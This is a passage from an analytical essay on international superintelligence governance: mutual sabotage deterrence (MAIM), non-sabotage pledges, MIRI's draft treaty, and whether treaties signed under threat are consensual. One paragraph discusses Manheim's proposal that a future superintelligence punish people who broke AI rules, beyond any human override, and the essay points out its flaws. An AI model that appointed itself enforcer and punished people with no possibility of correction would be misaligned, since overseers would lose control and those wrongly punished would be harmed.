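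Mazarr's pledge does not change the position of non-members. If the United States and China promised only to leave each other's projects alone, either could sabotage a French project without breaking the promise. They could easily extend the promise to everyone, since France would not have to give up anything in return.

### Leaving enforcement to the superintelligence

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (2026), the risk researcher David Manheim proposes an agreement that no state would have to enforce. Governments, companies and the public would declare that anyone who breaks a widely endorsed rule about AI should lose more than they gain by it. A future superintelligence would learn of this declaration, perhaps from its training data. If it shared human ideas of fairness, it might refuse to reward the people who had broken the rule to build it, or might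 punish them.

The punishment for cheating should exceed the gain because a cheat may escape punishment. Let *q* be the chance that the system honours the declaration. A cheat who expects to gain *G* if the system does not honour it, and to lose *P* if it does, has reason to hold back when *P* is greater than *G*(1 − *q*)/*q*. The loss must exceed the gain if *q* is 50%, and must be more than nine times the gain if *q* is 10%.

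The punishment would follow an actual breach, so no government would have to attack a laboratory because of a forecast. But if the system punished the wrong people, nobody could overrule it. It might also punish a state that had never endorsed the declaration, since Manheim expects even a "rogue actor" to fear being bound by the agreement. The threat of punishment would have the least effect on a government confident that its own system would obey. Manheim answers that such a system would be disastrous for its creators, but a government that agreed with him would already have a strong reason not to build it. He leaves countries and companies to agree on the rules.

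### Whether deterrence leads to agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM's tools "the scaffolding for legitimately enforceable agreements". It is hard to dispute that rivals who do not trust each other are unlikely to halt their projects unless they can detect and stop violations. MIRI agrees, and made Article 12 explicit because it considers deterrence central to the treaty. This supports including enforcement in an agreement, but it does not show that states should threaten each other before they have one.

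Hendrycks and Khoja also think deterrence would give states a reason to negotiate. They argue that states will not rush to accept verification without a strong cause, and that deterrence can pressure reluctant states into arrangements that benefit everyone. The ABM Treaty, which followed two decades of nuclear deterrence, gives this some support.

MIRI finds the plan circular. A state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but it needs inspections to tell whether its rival has crossed the line that would trigger the sabotage. It could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as the rival's ordinary data centres or power grid. MIRI calls this blackmail, notes that states have reason to resist it, and warns that anyone who obtained inspections this way would have to examine the results very carefully. Iran's refusal to readmit inspectors after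 the attacks on its nuclear facilities suggests that threats can also make a state less open.

Deterrence might not lead to an agreement. *Refining MAIM* reports that in tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects covertly while continuing to develop AI, though more slowly. The sample is small, and players in a game risk nothing, but the exercises show how two governments could come to accept mutual sabotage as routine without ever feeling enough pressure to negotiate.

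Washington and Beijing opened a dialogue in 2026, and neither government is known to have threatened the other's data centres beforehand, so states evidently do not need MAIM to start talking. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that the results have been correspondingly modest. Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included the November understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions. In Shenzhen that week, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

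No government is known to have proposed a treaty authorizing sabotage, or even Mazarr's pledge. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, has called for Congress to ban superintelligence, but that would be a domestic law. MIRI acknowledges that there is no political will for its treaty yet, and suggests that the two countries could begin with smaller steps, such as promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. That promise would protect many of the people MAIM puts at risk, without requiring either government to accept any sabotage of its own projects.

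### Signing under threat

If the threat of sabotage produced a treaty, a state that had signed out of fear might later deny that it had really consented. Its signature would still be better evidence of consent than its silence, because the government would have known what it was agreeing to, it might have obtained something in return, and its legislature could have debated the terms. But signing would not make a coerced agreement voluntary.

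In "Coercion" (1969), Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing what will happen to someone who refuses with what would have happened in the normal course of events. If the United States offers China advanced chips in return for accepting inspections, China can refuse and be no worse off than before. But if the United States says it will disable China's data centres unless China accepts inspections, that is a threat, because refusing would leave China much worse off. On Wertheimer's view, this threat undermines consent, as the robber's does, unless the United States has a right to carry it out.

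The difficult case is a leading state that says it will keep building superintelligence unless its rivals sign. This resembles ordinary bargaining in that the state threatens only to continue its own project, but if that project would let it dominate the others, refusing exposes them to something at least as bad as sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a bid for dominance can be coercive too. A treaty the leader obtained this way would be no more freely agreed than one its rivals obtained by threatening its data centres.

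Mutual vulnerability can make it harder for either side to extract unfair terms in a treaty. Suppose a treaty would create benefits worth 100 for two states to divide, and they would get nothing without it. If neither can threaten the other and they share the gains equally, each gets 50. Now suppose state A can do 40 units of damage to state B while losing 10 itself, and will do so if the talks fail. Failure would leave A with −10 and B with −40, so the treaty is worth 150 more to them together than failure. If each gains half of that, A gets 65 and B gets 35. If B can make the same threat against A, failure would leave both with −50, and dividing the gains equally again gives each of them 50.

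When the threats are equal, they need not distort the treaty's terms, and neither state profits from having made them. This is a reason to regard a treaty between mutually vulnerable states as fairer than one that an invulnerable state imposes. Such a treaty may still be involuntary, since a state that wanted no treaty may sign only to avoid the threatened damage. The legal rule on coerced treaties also makes no exception for mutual threats, so if two states reached a treaty by threatening each other with missile strikes, it might bind neither of them.

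If a state signed a treaty out of fear but stayed in it for many years when it could have left without penalty, its continued membership would be good evidence that it had come to consent. Staying in the treaty MIRI drafted would not be such evidence, because a state that left would lose its large clusters of chips and remain open to attack.
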